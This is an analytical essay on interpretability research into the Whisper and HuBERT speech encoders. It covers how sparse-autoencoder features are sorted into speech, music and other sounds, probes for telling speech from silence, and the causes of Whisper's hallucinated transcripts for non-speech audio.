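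A true silence detector should respond the same way to the same silence wherever it occurs. To test this, one could insert a second of recorded room sound before speech, after speech, between two words and into a recording with no speech, and compare a feature's activation across the four cases. Repeating the test with digital zeros would show whether the feature responds differently to padding and to a quiet room.

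## How are the features divided among speech, music and other sounds?

Only a handful of the thousands of features are for laughter, birdsong or pauses. Aparin and colleagues also tried to sort all 6,144 features in each dictionary into three domains (speech, music and other sounds) by counting how often each feature is active in recordings of each kind. In Whisper small, music had the most features and other sounds had hardly any, an odd result for a model trained to transcribe speech. The counting method largely explains the shortage of features for other sounds, but the abundance of music features is harder to explain.

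### Counting by frame and by clip

For each feature, Aparin and colleagues computed two frequencies per domain. The frame-level frequency is the share of the domain's frames in which the feature is active. The clip-level frequency is the share of its clips in which the feature is active at least once, even for a single frame. The feature gets the label of domain i if

f_i − f_k ≥ τ for every other domain k

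where f is the frequency and τ is a threshold. The clip-level thresholds are 0.5 and 0.3, and the frame-level ones are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.04.

Suppose a feature is active in 60 per cent of music clips, 25 per cent of sound clips and 5 per cent of speech clips. The music rate is 35 points above the next highest, so the feature counts as a music feature at a threshold of 0.3 but gets no label at 0.5.

Aparin and colleagues repeated the comparison for every pair of domains. In this example, music leads speech by 55 points and other sounds lead speech by 20, so at the 0.3 threshold the feature is labelled only as a music feature. If its frequency in sound clips rose from 25 to 40 per cent, music would lead other sounds by only 20 points, and the three-way comparison would give no label. But music and other sounds would each lead speech by more than 30 points, so the pairwise comparisons would give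 the feature both labels. Aparin and colleagues don't explain how they merged the labels, but the sets could overlap only if labels from different pairs were combined, because a single comparison gives a feature at most one label.

The frame-level thresholds are quite demanding, so the frame-level shares are bound to be small. To lead by 4 points, a feature must be active in at least 4 per cent of a domain's frames, five times the average of 0.8 per cent. The frequencies of all the features add up to about 50, the number active in an average frame, so at most about 1,250 features (50 / 0.04) could qualify in any one domain.

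### More music than speech

The percentages that Aparin and colleagues report for each layer leave out features with two labels.

| Measure | Whisper small | HuBERT base |
|---|---|---|
| Music features, by clip | About 20–28%, highest near layer 5 | No figure given |
| Speech features, by clip | Up to about 13% in the middle layers, a few per cent by layer 7 | More than in Whisper |
| Speech features, by frame | About 2% at layer 6 and 3.5% at layer 7 | Fewer than in Whisper |
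| Features for other sounds | Few, mainly by frame | Almost none |
| Typical activation by clip, layers 6 and 7 | 3–6 for music, 0.5–2 for the rest | 0.4–1.0 in every domain |

If the percentages refer to the whole dictionary, 28 per cent is about 1,700 features and 3.5 per cent is about 215. Each of those 215 features is active in at least 4 per cent of speech frames, so this small group makes up at least eight or nine of the roughly 50 features active in an average speech frame.

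Between layers 6 and 7, Whisper's speech features become rarer when counted by clip but more common when counted by frame. The table uses two invented features to show how this can happen. In this example, each clip lasts ten seconds (500 frames) and activations are scattered at random.

| | Speech frames | Music frames | Speech clips | Music clips | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.2% | 0.01% | 63% | 5% | Speech, by clip only |
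| Feature B | 6% | 0.5% | 100% | 92% | Speech, by frame only |

Feature A is rare but occurs almost only in speech, while feature B is common in speech and also occurs briefly in most music. A shift from features like A to features like B would produce the pattern in Whisper. Aparin and colleagues interpret the change as a move towards encoding speech locally, frame by frame. This is consistent with the shift from A to B, because a feature for a single vowel would behave like B. They also suggest that differences in training tasks and data make HuBERT more sensitive to properties of a whole recording and Whisper more sensitive to local detail.

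### Why there are so few features for other sounds

In most layers of both models, the speech set is separate from the other two, while the music set contains nearly all of the set for other sounds. Under the labelling rule, a feature can have both non-speech labels only if it is rarest in speech. So nearly every feature that is clearly more common in everyday sounds than in speech is also clearly more common in music than in speech. "Not speech" might describe these features better than "music" or "sound".

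This fits Sadov's examples of features that group sounds by shape, since a feature that responds to the steady pitch of a car horn would probably also respond to held notes in music. Aparin and colleagues give a similar explanation, that many sound features are active more often in music than in the sound collections.

But the test could hardly have found features for particular sounds. A feature must be active in at least 30 per cent of sound clips to qualify at the lower clip-level threshold. Dogs are one of the 50 classes in ESC-50, so a perfect dog feature would be active in only 2 per cent of the clips and get no label. The laughter feature that passed the label search would presumably fail here too. Speech is much more uniform, and a feature for "m" would be active in most spoken sentences. Drums, chords and sustained notes likewise recur across many music tracks.

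The near-absence of sound features therefore shows that few features respond to everyday sounds in general but not to music. The sounds of a dog, a tap and a jackhammer may share no acoustic property that music lacks. The result doesn't show that Whisper has few features for everyday sounds.

### Does the dictionary mirror its training mix?

Aparin and colleagues trained on a mix of 45 per cent music, 40 per cent speech and 15 per cent other sounds. Multiplying each collection's hours of audio by the weight they gave it roughly reproduces this mix. MTG-Jamendo, the only collection they classed as music, has 3,777 hours and a weight of 2, which makes it 46 per cent of the weighted total. LibriHeavy, a very large audiobook collection, supplies about four fifths of the speech despite a weight of 0.1.

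There is a good theoretical reason to expect the mix to matter. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of allocating a limited number of dictionary entries. The SAE minimises

Σ p_i L_i(n_i)

where p_i is how often pattern i occurs in the training data, n_i is the number of entries spent on it and L_i is the remaining error. If each pattern needs just one entry, the best dictionary of N entries covers the N most common patterns. A pattern found in 1 per cent of music frames makes up 0.45 per cent of all frames in this mix. An equally common pattern within other sounds makes up only 0.15 per cent, so it is the more likely of the two to miss out.

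In experiments on language models, the training data also affected what SAEs learned. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares SAEs trained on the same small chatbot. It reports that an SAE trained on web text failed to find a sparse, interpretable version of the direction in the chatbot's activations linked to refusing requests, and that training on chat data helped to reconstruct this direction.

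The mix of training audio probably explains some of the shortage of sound features. It does not explain well why music features outnumber speech features, because the SAEs were trained on nearly as much speech as music, yet at clip level Whisper's peak for music is about twice its peak for speech. It also cannot explain why speech features decline after layer 6, since every layer's SAE was trained on the same audio. HuBERT's SAEs were trained on the same collections, with the same dictionary size, but did not develop a group of unusually strong music features, so something about Whisper, or how its activations were processed, must also contribute.

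HuBERT's music features are harder to interpret because the model was trained on audiobooks, so music was unfamiliar to it. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models and found that unfamiliar text can make their features less reproducible. For Pythia 2.8B, 29 per cent of features matched between SAEs trained from two random starting points on the model's own output, but only 13 per cent matched when the SAEs were trained on a collection of instructions. The effect did not appear when they compared a model's own output with ordinary web text. HuBERT's music features may therefore reflect the SAE more than HuBERT itself, though nobody has tested this in speech encoders.

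### Does Whisper really devote more features to music?

Some features can represent the same thing, so a count of features can exceed the number of distinct things they represent. Aparin and colleagues looked for near-duplicates, which are pairs of features mostly active in the same frames. In Whisper's fourth layer, close to the peak for music, 1,328 features (more than a fifth of the dictionary) had a near-duplicate on music, compared with 755 on LibriSpeech. In HuBERT's fourth layer, only 30 features had a near-duplicate on music.

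The paper doesn't report how many of the 1,328 have the music label. If most do, the percentages could greatly overstate the number of distinct music features. Whisper's figure for music had fallen to 65 by layer 12, so duplication matters mainly in the earlier half of the encoder.

An SAE can also divide one continuous property among many features. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points around a circle, and the SAEs covered the circle with features that were each active on one arc. More features gave shorter arcs and a slightly lower loss. Pitch or loudness in music might likewise take up many features, leaving fewer for rarer sounds. It is unclear whether this happens in practice, because the benefit of extra features soon levelled off when the points also varied in distance from the centre.

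Another explanation, from Aparin and colleagues, is that Whisper compresses speech more strongly or represents it more efficiently than music. If so, a small number of speech features would be a sign of good training rather than poor coverage of speech. This is plausible because a compact code for the sounds that make up words would help Whisper transcribe speech. But counting SAE features can't show whether the code is efficient or the SAE failed to decompose it.

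The music features activate more strongly than the others, at 3 to 6 compared with 0.5 to 2, which seems like better evidence that Whisper treats music differently. But an activation's size depends partly on the SAE, because halving the length of a feature's column in W_dec and doubling its activation gives the same reconstruction. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies the same type of SAE to maps, avoids this ambiguity by resetting every column to length 1 before each training step. Aparin and colleagues don't mention doing this.

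Activation strength also affects how often features are active. Aparin and colleagues' published code normally uses a fixed activation threshold learned in training, so the number of active features varies from clip to clip. If music produces larger activations, more features will clear the threshold on music and become candidates for a music label. For its stability tests, the paper describes a different procedure that keeps an average of exactly 50 features per frame in every recording. It doesn't specify which procedure the domain analysis used.

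### Clip length, padding and singing

Clip-level frequency depends on how long the clips are. If a feature is active in a share p of frames, at random, the chance that it is active at least once in n frames is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.1 per cent, the feature would be active in 22 per cent of five-second clips and 78 per cent of 30-second clips, a gap of 56 points. If the sound clips lasted five seconds and the music clips 30, it would count as a music feature even at the stricter threshold, although it is equally common in both kinds of audio. Real activations come in runs, which weakens the effect, but a feature would still be more likely to be active in a longer clip.

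It is unclear whether Aparin and colleagues used longer clips for music than for other sounds. *MuSLCAT* (2021), a paper on music tagging, reports that tracks in MTG-Jamendo last at least 30 seconds and average about 224. Clips in ESC-50 last five seconds. But Aparin and colleagues may have cut the tracks. The frame totals for their stability tests imply 30 seconds per LibriSpeech recording and about three seconds per music or FSD50K clip. Thirty seconds is implausibly long for an average LibriSpeech recording, so the totals may be in the wrong order. If they are correct and the domain analysis used similar clips, clip length favoured speech over music.

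Padding clips to 30 seconds could distort the frame-level results for Whisper. A feature active in 12 per cent of a five-second sound clip's frames is active in only 2 per cent of the padded clip's frames, assuming it is inactive during the padding. This puts it below the 4 per cent threshold. In a 30-second music clip, which needs no padding, the same feature would stay at 12 per cent. HuBERT doesn't need a 30-second window, so the problem could affect only Whisper. The paper doesn't say whether the padded frames were left out.

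MTG-Jamendo also contains singing. *Academic Text-to-Music Grand Challenge* (Hsieh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition whose entrants had to remove the vocals with a source-separation model to train on purely instrumental music. Singing could shift the results in either direction. A feature specific to sung notes would add to the music count, while a vowel feature would be active in both speech and songs and might lose its speech label.

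Under the labelling rule, a feature that is common in speech and singing but rare in other sounds should get both the speech and music labels. Since the speech set is separate from the music set in most layers, there can't be many such features, so singing probably had a limited effect. One reason may be the choice of music. *Music Classification* (2021), a tutorial, lists electronic music as the collection's largest genre, with 16,480 of about 55,000 tracks, followed by soundtracks. Many of these tracks are presumably instrumental.

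### Which collections count as what

Aparin and colleagues classed DEMAND, which they describe as environmental noise, under sounds in the training mix but under speech in the domain analysis. The speech label may well be right, because the paper they cite for DEMAND is about removing noise from speech, and elsewhere they use it as a source of noisy speech. The inconsistency barely affects the training mix, since DEMAND supplied only about 0.1 per cent of the audio. It could matter more in the domain analysis, because background noise in the speech set makes noise features more frequent there and narrows the lead of other sounds over speech.

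MUSAN has the opposite problem, because even its speech and music count as "sounds" in the training mix. Its high weight gives it over a fifth of that category. Without MUSAN, other sounds made up closer to 12 per cent of the training audio than 15. MUSAN is not on the list for the domain analysis, so it can't have affected the labelling directly.

The sound collections in the domain analysis also contain speech and music. FSD50K and VGGSound, a collection of clips from online videos, both include musical instruments, which may help explain why the sound and music sets overlap. Aparin and colleagues removed FSD50K clips with speech labels for a later experiment on hallucination, but they don't mention doing so for the domain analysis.

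The music domain, by contrast, contains only one collection, MTG-Jamendo. Anything peculiar to that collection, such as studio mixing or MP3 compression, could be mistaken for a property of music. A second music collection with different recording conditions would help rule this out.

### A fairer comparison

Much of the analysis could be repeated without training anything new, because Aparin and colleagues have published the SAEs and the labelling code. This would involve cutting every recording to the same length, matching the loudness, discarding padded frames and keeping the same average number of active features in each domain. The clips of other sounds should contain no speech or instruments. Removing the vocals from half of the music clips would show which labels depend on singing. The separation software should also process some instrumental tracks, in case it leaves traces that the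 encoder detects.

Scoring each kind of sound separately would make the domains more comparable. One could test each feature on dogs, rain, violins, drums, male speech and female speech, then count the features in each domain that are specific to at least one kind. Each domain should have the same number of kinds, since every additional kind gives a feature another chance to be counted, and near-duplicates should count once.

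Testing the effect of the training mix would require new SAEs, and the published code doesn't include the training program. The most direct experiment would be to train some SAEs on equal amounts of speech, music and other sounds, and others on the original mix with the shares of music and other sounds swapped. If music features fell to a few per cent of Whisper's total after the swap, the original result would mostly reflect the mix. Each version would need several random seeds, because two SAEs trained on the same audio can end up with different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that, in a language-model experiment, about 35 per cent of features appeared in only one SAE across nine seeds.

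## At what depth are speech and non-speech told apart?

According to the domain counts, Whisper's speech features change between layers 6 and 7, but the counts don't show how early speech can be distinguished from other audio. Linear probes trained on one layer at a time test this more directly. A probe can separate silence from fluent speech almost perfectly at the first layer, while other distinctions become easier to detect in deeper layers.

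### Silence and speech at the first layer

The simplest layer-by-layer test comes from *Where Do AED Hallucinations Come From?*, a blog post by a developer with the handle pzulawski. AEDs are speech recognisers with an encoder and a decoder, like Whisper. The post doesn't name the model it tests, but it can't be a standard Whisper, because its vectors have 1,792 numbers and the largest Whisper's have 1,280.

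The developer wanted to know why this model sometimes wrote words for clips without speech. The encoder may not have represented the difference between speech and non-speech, or the decoder may have failed to use it. The developer ran 1,500 clips of each kind through the encoder and trained a linear probe on each layer's time-averaged vectors. Accuracy was between 0.999 and 1.000 at every layer, including the first.

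This test was easy by design, since most of the non-speech clips were pure silence and the speech was dense and fluent. The non-speech clips also came from the model's training data and the speech clips did not, so the two sets may have differed in other ways, such as length or recording conditions.

The clips that fell between the two groups contained crowd noise, shouts, background conversations or lyrics sung over music. The developer took this gradual transition as suggestive evidence that the probe measures how speech-like a sound is. That is plausible, since all of these clips contain human voices. But the developer found them by checking which clips lay in the gap, which is weaker evidence than choosing sounds in advance and checking where they fall. Loud sounds without voices, such as a drill or a violin, would have been a better test.

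### Could loudness explain it?

Silence is quieter than speech, so a probe could score very well by measuring loudness alone. Suppose speech clips are on average 30 decibels louder than silent ones, and loudness within each group follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 decibels. A single threshold halfway between the averages would sort the clips with an accuracy of

Φ(15 / 5) = 99.9 per cent

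where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. These numbers are invented, but the gap between silence and fluent speech could easily be that large. The post gives no result for a probe on the raw spectrogram, which is the baseline one would need to show that the encoder adds anything.

Early layers probably also encode loudness. *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that Whisper's early layers mostly encode fine spectral detail and the acoustic envelope (the rise and fall of loudness). Deeper layers increasingly encode speech sounds and how the speaker produces them.

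*Probing Whisper for Dysarthric Speech in Detection and Assessment* (2025) used probes on a fine-tuned Whisper medium to detect dysarthria, a condition in which poor muscle control makes speech unclear. The earliest layers did about as well as the 80 spectrogram bands that the model takes as input. A larger set of spectral measurements that included pitch did about as well as the third layer. Without these baselines, a reader might have credited the first few layers with information that simple measurements already provide.

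A similar concern applies to detecting synthetic speech. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026) examines how much the apparent ranking of layers in WavLM, an encoder trained without transcripts, depends on silence in the recordings.

The most useful loudness baseline for telling speech from non-speech comes from *ClusterVAD* (El Hajal and Magimai.-Doss, 2026). It compares scoring individual frames by their energy alone with scoring them by a method based on the tenth layer of HuBERT large. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen speech frame scores higher than a randomly chosen non-speech frame. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

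| Recordings | Energy alone (%) | HuBERT large (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings, no added noise | 90.6 | 97.1 |
| Meetings, noise as strong as the speech | 69.2 | 91.1 |
| Audiobooks, noise 20 decibels below the speech | 93.3 | 98.4 |
| Audiobooks, noise 5 decibels above the speech | 63.2 | 89.6 |

Energy separates speech from non-speech well in quiet recordings, even for a single 20-millisecond frame. Averaging over a whole clip should make it more reliable, so loudness alone should give a near-perfect score on silent clips. In heavy noise, energy becomes unreliable, while HuBERT's accuracy falls much less, so HuBERT's tenth layer must contain information about speech beyond loudness. It is unknown whether the first layer of the unnamed recogniser does too.

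### Sorting frames without labels

ClusterVAD is a method for voice activity detection, the task of marking when somebody is speaking. It divides audio frames into clusters without labelled examples. El Hajal and Magimai.-Doss ran 1.8 hours of one person reading English through a frozen encoder, kept the 128 main directions of variation in its output, scaled them to equal variance and used k-means to group the frames into 100 clusters.

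They then used sonority to label each cluster as speech or non-speech. Sonority is an acoustic measure that is high for vowels and voiced consonants and low for non-speech. For a frame x_t in a new recording, the method computes the probability p(k | x_t) of each cluster k from how close the frame is to the cluster's centre, and adds up the speech clusters:

P(speech | x_t) = Σ p(k | x_t)

El Hajal and Magimai.-Doss tried this on every layer of 11 encoders, all trained without transcripts. They measured the error on recorded meetings, as the total duration of missed speech and false alarms divided by the duration of actual speech. Pauses of 0.2 seconds or more counted as non-speech. Some of their results were:

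| Encoder | Error at best layer (%) | Median error over layers (%) | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| data2vec 2.0 base | 9.0 | 10.2 | 0 of 12 |
| HuBERT large | 9.3 | 10.9 | 10 of 24 |
| WavLM Base+ | 11.0 | 13.2 | 12 of 12 |
| HuBERT base | 12.1 | 13.7 | 10 of 12 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 16.7 | 21.5 | 9 of 12 |
| Spectral measurements, no encoder | 30.2 | – | – |

Layer 0 is the input to the first transformer layer. The best layer can evidently be anywhere from the start of the network to the end. In most encoders the choice of layer matters little, because the median layer is only slightly worse than the best. This fits better with a distinction between speech and non-speech that appears early and persists than with one that emerges at a particular depth.

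The last row uses 39 spectral measurements of the kind that supplied HuBERT's first training labels. Their error is far higher than that of the encoders, but the size of the gap depends on how the method turns probabilities into decisions, and here it applies one threshold to all recordings. When El Hajal and Magimai.-Doss fitted the decision to each recording separately, the error of the spectral measurements on meetings fell to 13.9 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent for the best encoders. On interviews, the spectral measurements had an error of 7.9 per cent, and the three selected encoders had errors between 7.1 and 8.3 per cent. Simple measurements can therefore be enough for clean speech if the decision adapts to the recording.

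Speech and non-speech don't form two natural clusters. The error for OLIVE-J, an encoder from the same researchers, was 8.3 per cent with 100 clusters, 11.1 per cent with ten and 46.5 per cent with two. The scaling step may be part of the reason, because it gives minor directions as much weight as major ones. Still, the result suggests that "speech" here is a collection of many sound groups that can be labelled by sonority, and the network need not have a single unit or direction for it.

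A much smaller network gives a similar result. Bovbjerg, Østergaard and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Robust Target-Speaker Voice Activity Detection Through Self-Supervised Pretraining*, trained an encoder with two layers and 64 numbers per frame. It learned to use noisy speech to predict the clean spectrogram three frames (30 milliseconds) later. When they projected its output onto two dimensions, noisy speech and noise were already separate before any training on labels, but the voices of different speakers were mixed together.

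This shows that separating speech from non-speech doesn't require a deep network. But the training task rewarded removing noise, which directly encouraged the separation. The evidence is also only a plot, with no accuracy score and no plot of the input for comparison. Bovbjerg and colleagues also found that the encoder performed poorly as a voice detector when they froze it and trained only what came after it. It became useful when they trained the whole network further, and the pretraining then improved average precision by about 2 points over training on labels alone.

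### Clean and "noisy" speech in Whisper

Glazer and colleagues trained probes on Whisper large-v3 to separate LibriSpeech's "clean" recordings from its "other" ones. Accuracy rose from 58.4 per cent at layer 0 to a peak of 90.0 per cent at layer 27, a much greater depth than in the other results. But this peak may not show where Whisper tells speech from noise, because LibriSpeech's "other" label marks recordings that were hard for an earlier recogniser to transcribe, whether or not they were noisy.

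According to the dataset card on Hugging Face, that recogniser was trained on readings of the *Wall Street Journal*, and the compilers ranked speakers by word error rate and split the ranking roughly in the middle. The speakers in the "other" test set came from the third quarter of the ranking, according to *Quantizing Whisper-small* (2025), so they weren't the hardest to recognise. The corpus's own notes, also on Hugging Face, include a warning that the classification used "very crude automated means".

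The probe therefore detected something associated with being hard to transcribe, and noise is only one possible cause of that difficulty. The probe didn't just memorise voices, because each speaker belongs to only one subset and the test speakers were new. But the clean test set has only 40 speakers for its 2,620 recordings. One speaker's voice or microphone may lead the probe to misclassify dozens of recordings, so the 90.0 per cent figure is less precise than the number of recordings suggests.

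Accuracy for the speaker's gender rose with depth in much the same way, from 55.5 per cent at layer 0 to 94.6 per cent at layer 25, so the rise is not specific to noise. The low starting point is odd, because men's and women's voices usually differ in pitch and average spectrum, and the spectrogram contains both. The probes may have been poor at reading the early layers.

One possible cause is padding, which can dominate the average for a short recording. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), which also probes Whisper, reports averaging over padded frames as well as real ones. Glazer and colleagues also averaged over time, but don't specify whether they excluded the padding. If they included it, the voice would have had little influence on the averages in early layers. In deeper layers, attention could have copied information about the voice into the padded frames, as it did with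 inserted silence in HuBERT.

### What reaches the decoder

Glazer and colleagues tested how well speech and non-speech could be told apart in Whisper's decoder, not its encoder. They used 400 clips of each, focusing on non-speech clips that Whisper had transcribed as coherent words. A probe on the decoder's last-token vector was 100 per cent accurate at layers 10 to 28 and 99.17 per cent accurate at layer 31. If they held out 30 per cent of the clips for testing, as they did in another decoder experiment, the probe made two errors in 240 clips at layer 31.

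These layer numbers are weak evidence about depth in the encoder, because the decoder receives only the encoder's final output, which must already contain the information in some form. A perfect score could also come from differences in transcript length. The speech clips were mostly read sentences, which have long transcripts, while invented transcripts for noise tend to be short, so the last token's position in the text could be enough to tell them apart. Glazer and colleagues checked that transcript lengths matched in their experiment on word errors, but they don't mention such a check here.

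In a later post about the unnamed recogniser, *AED Hallucinations*, Pzulawski used a probe to distinguish real transcripts from words that the model had written for audio with little or no speech. The probe's accuracy rose from 0.942 in the first of the decoder's four layers to 0.973 in the last. With only the first word of each transcript, the last layer still reached 0.972, so transcript length can't explain the result. With clips of similar duration, accuracy fell to 0.894 in the first layer but only to 0.969 in the last, so some of the early separation had apparently come from clip length.

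So the decoder receives the distinction, but does the distinction affect what it writes? A steering experiment in another of the posts, *AED Hallucinations*, subtitled "Causal Intervention", suggests that it can. At layer 2 of the encoder, the developer changed each frame's vector a along the probe's direction w, a vector of length 1:

a ← a + α · D · w

Here D is the distance between the centres of the speech and non-speech groups along w. Negative values of α push the vector further towards non-speech. Of 100 new non-speech clips, about 35 had produced words, and this push left 18 of them with no text. Pushing towards speech made some clips produce text when they had produced none before, including one that repeated "I'm" more than a hundred times.

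All 18 clips for which the model wrote phrases such as "Thank you" had started close to the centre of the non-speech group, so the encoder is unlikely to have encoded them as speech.

The experiment is weaker evidence about how the model normally works. The push moved the vectors for the 18 clips about three times the distance between the two groups, well outside their usual range. The developer didn't test a push of the same size in a random direction, so some of the silencing could come from the disturbance itself. Only one of 100 speech clips changed, but the formula for α reduced the push almost to zero for anything near the speech group. If the direction mainly represents loudness, the decoder may just write less when the encoder's output resembles that of a quieter recording.

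Even if a probe can detect speech at layer 1, Whisper's decoder may also be unable to use that information until the last layers have transformed it. Glazer and colleagues gave the decoder the output of intermediate encoder layers for recordings of speech. Layers up to 22 mostly produced empty transcripts or stray punctuation, and only the last two layers consistently produced fluent, correct transcripts.

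### An early split, a later one, or both?

Each layer works only from the output of the one before, so a deeper layer can't add information about a recording. It can only make the information easier to read, which matters a lot when a probe averages over time. Suppose a steady noise has the same averaged spectrogram as a spoken sentence. A probe on the averages can't separate them, even though speech rises and falls in loudness several times a second and the noise doesn't. If a later layer detects that rhythm and marks it in every frame, the difference will survive averaging and the probe will be able to tell the two apart.

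An early acoustic split is therefore compatible with later refinement, and there is some evidence for both. Silence and fluent speech are separable at the first layer, and most layers of the encoders trained without transcripts separate speech from pauses about equally well. However, the non-speech clips for which Whisper will write words become easier to distinguish from other non-speech clips in deeper encoder layers (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*).

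It is less clear at what depth, if any, Whisper's encoder separates speech from sounds that resemble it. A much harder test than silence would use steady noise with a matched spectrum, speech played backwards, wordless singing and laughter, all as loud as the speech. If a probe could not tell these sounds from speech at layer 1 but could at layer 20, the early split would be between quiet and loud sound, or between simple and complex sound, and the encoder would separate speech itself later.

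## Why does Whisper write words when nobody is speaking?

Glazer and colleagues' probe showed that the decoder's vectors distinguish speech from non-speech, even for clips that Whisper turns into words. So Whisper's hallucinations don't seem to come from a lack of information, but that information doesn't reliably stop the decoder from writing. To find out why, researchers have switched off parts of the decoder, retrained the model and steered features in the encoder.

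Other speech recognisers have the same problem. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising whispered speech, reports that three newer recognisers wrote text for recordings of noise alone. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each did so for 25.2 per cent of the recordings, and FunASR for 29.3 per cent.

### Stock phrases and barking dogs

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest survey of what Whisper writes when nobody is speaking, *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*. They ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings without speech, most of them from AudioSet. They removed clips whose labels suggested voices or singing. They also removed all music, because the labels didn't reliably separate instrumental pieces from songs, and added about 9,300 files of artificial noise and silence. Whisper wrote words or numbers for 40.3 per cent of the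 recordings.

Much of this text consists of a few stock phrases. "Thank you" made up 24.8 per cent of the hallucinations and "thanks for watching" another 10.3 per cent. The next most common were "so", "thank you for watching" and "the". A credit to the subtitling community Amara made up about 0.5 per cent. About 9 per cent of the hallucinations involved looping, in which the decoder keeps repeating the same words.

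Barański and colleagues trace the stock phrases to video captions in Whisper's training data. Videos often end with music or silence while a caption thanks viewers or credits the subtitler. If the training data included such endings, Whisper was sometimes trained to output "thanks for watching" for audio without speech. This explanation is plausible given the phrases, but OpenAI hasn't published the data that would confirm it.

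Other outputs have some connection to the sound. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) lists a barking dog transcribed as "dog, dog, dog, dog" and a car horn transcribed as "the train is coming up". In these cases, information about the sound apparently reached the decoder and influenced the words it produced. The same list also includes outputs with no obvious connection to the sound: "thank you" for a jackhammer and "you" for frying.

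Every broad type of sound that Barański and colleagues tested caused Whisper to hallucinate. Across 8,272 AudioSet clips, the hallucination rate ranged from 31.4 per cent for background and environmental sounds to 48.9 per cent for sounds without a clear source. The rate for animal sounds was 40.2 per cent, but 21 per cent of the hallucinations they caused were loops, about twice the share for most other sounds. The researchers mention outputs such as "bark" and "woof".

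Whisper's output depends on a clip's length as well as its sound. Barański and colleagues took 200 clips and cut or repeated them to different lengths. Whisper wrote text for 52.1 per cent of the clips at one second, 11.6 per cent at ten seconds, 27.4 per cent at 20 seconds and 62.3 per cent at 30 seconds. When it wrote text, this matched its output for the original clip in fewer than a third of cases. Padding can't fully explain these rates, because they were high both for the one-second versions, which had the most padding, and for the 30-second versions, which had none.

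Silence can also make Whisper write unspoken words when a recording contains speech. When the researchers added silence before or after sentences that Whisper had transcribed correctly, 17.1 per cent of the new transcripts contained a loop or a known stock phrase. When they added other non-speech sounds, the figure was 21.1 per cent.

### What counts as a hallucination?

Published rates for the same model differ a lot because researchers count in different ways. Three groups ran Whisper large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, the collection of city sounds. One of them, *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025), counted every clip for which the model produced any output. Another, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, first discarded the text of clips with a no-speech probability above 0.6, then counted what was left.

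Aparin and colleagues, in their June 2026 study of hallucination, used Whisper's two confidence scores, the no-speech probability p and the average log-probability l of the written tokens, without checking the text. They counted every clip that Whisper's standard filter would let through, which means every clip with

p < 0.6 or l > −1

An l of −1 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37 per cent per token.

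| Study | What counts | Rate for large-v3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Any output | 99.97 |
| Aparin and colleagues, June 2026 | p < 0.6 or l > −1 | 96.0 |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Text left after rejecting clips with p > 0.6 | 76.1 |

Under the rule in the second row, a clip counts if Whisper assigns high probability to its text, even when the no-speech probability is 0.99. A clip may also count if Whisper correctly writes nothing. Whisper's published code includes the end-of-text token in the average, so l is close to zero when Whisper assigns high probability to ending the text immediately.

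A count of "any output" can include output with no words. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested Whisper large-v3 on 42 clips of room tone, the faint background noise of an empty room. The model produced output for all 42 clips, but 16 of the outputs contained only marks such as a full stop.

Whisper's confidence scores are also a poor guide to hallucination in real speech. Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, used recordings of company earnings calls. Human annotators had marked invented text in about a quarter of large-v3's transcripts of these calls. A classifier that used the no-speech probability, the average log-probability and a measure of repetition had an F1 of only 23.6 per cent. One that used the decoder's internal vectors reached between 62 and 66 per cent, depending on the test. These recordings contain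 speech, so the figures may not apply to non-speech sounds such as a jackhammer, but they show that the decoder's vectors contain information about its errors that the confidence scores lack.

### A missing kind of training example

Whisper's training suggests one reason why it writes text for non-speech. In training, the "no speech" token took the place of the language token, so words nearly always followed a language token. During transcription, the software inserts a language token whatever the no-speech probability is, and the decoder has had little training in leaving the transcript empty after that token. The software uses the no-speech probability only afterwards, to help decide whether to discard the text.

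Two rows of the table give a rough idea of how much this could explain. Wang and colleagues got output for practically every clip, while Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala had 76 per cent left after rejecting those with a high no-speech probability. Whisper therefore seems to have written something for about a quarter of the clips even though the no-speech probability was high. This is only an estimate, because the two groups used different software. For the other three quarters, the no-speech probability was too low, which the language token can't explain.

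The stock phrases are also highly probable outputs for the model, not just the result of a careless search. Whisper can pick the most probable token at each step, or it can use beam search, which keeps several candidate transcripts and usually finds a more probable one overall. Barański and colleagues tried both on speech with added sounds. With five candidates instead of one, the share of recordings with a loop or a known stock phrase rose from 19.5 to 28.2 per cent. Their breakdown implies that loops stayed at about 15 per cent of recordings, while stock phrases rose from about 5 to 15 per cent.

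### Switching off parts of the decoder

Wang and colleagues suspected that a few of the decoder's self-attention heads, which let each token take in information from the tokens before it, were responsible. Each of large-v3's 32 decoder layers has 20 of these heads, numbered 0 to 19. They switched off one head number at a time across all the layers and measured how often Whisper still produced output for UrbanSound8K.

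Masking number 1 lowered the hallucination rate by more than 30 percentage points. Masking numbers 1, 6 and 11 together lowered it from 99.97 to 24.1 per cent, while the word error rate on clean LibriSpeech recordings rose from 2.1 to 3.6 per cent. Masking number 0 as well raised the hallucination rate to 28.9 per cent and the word error rate to 15.9 per cent.

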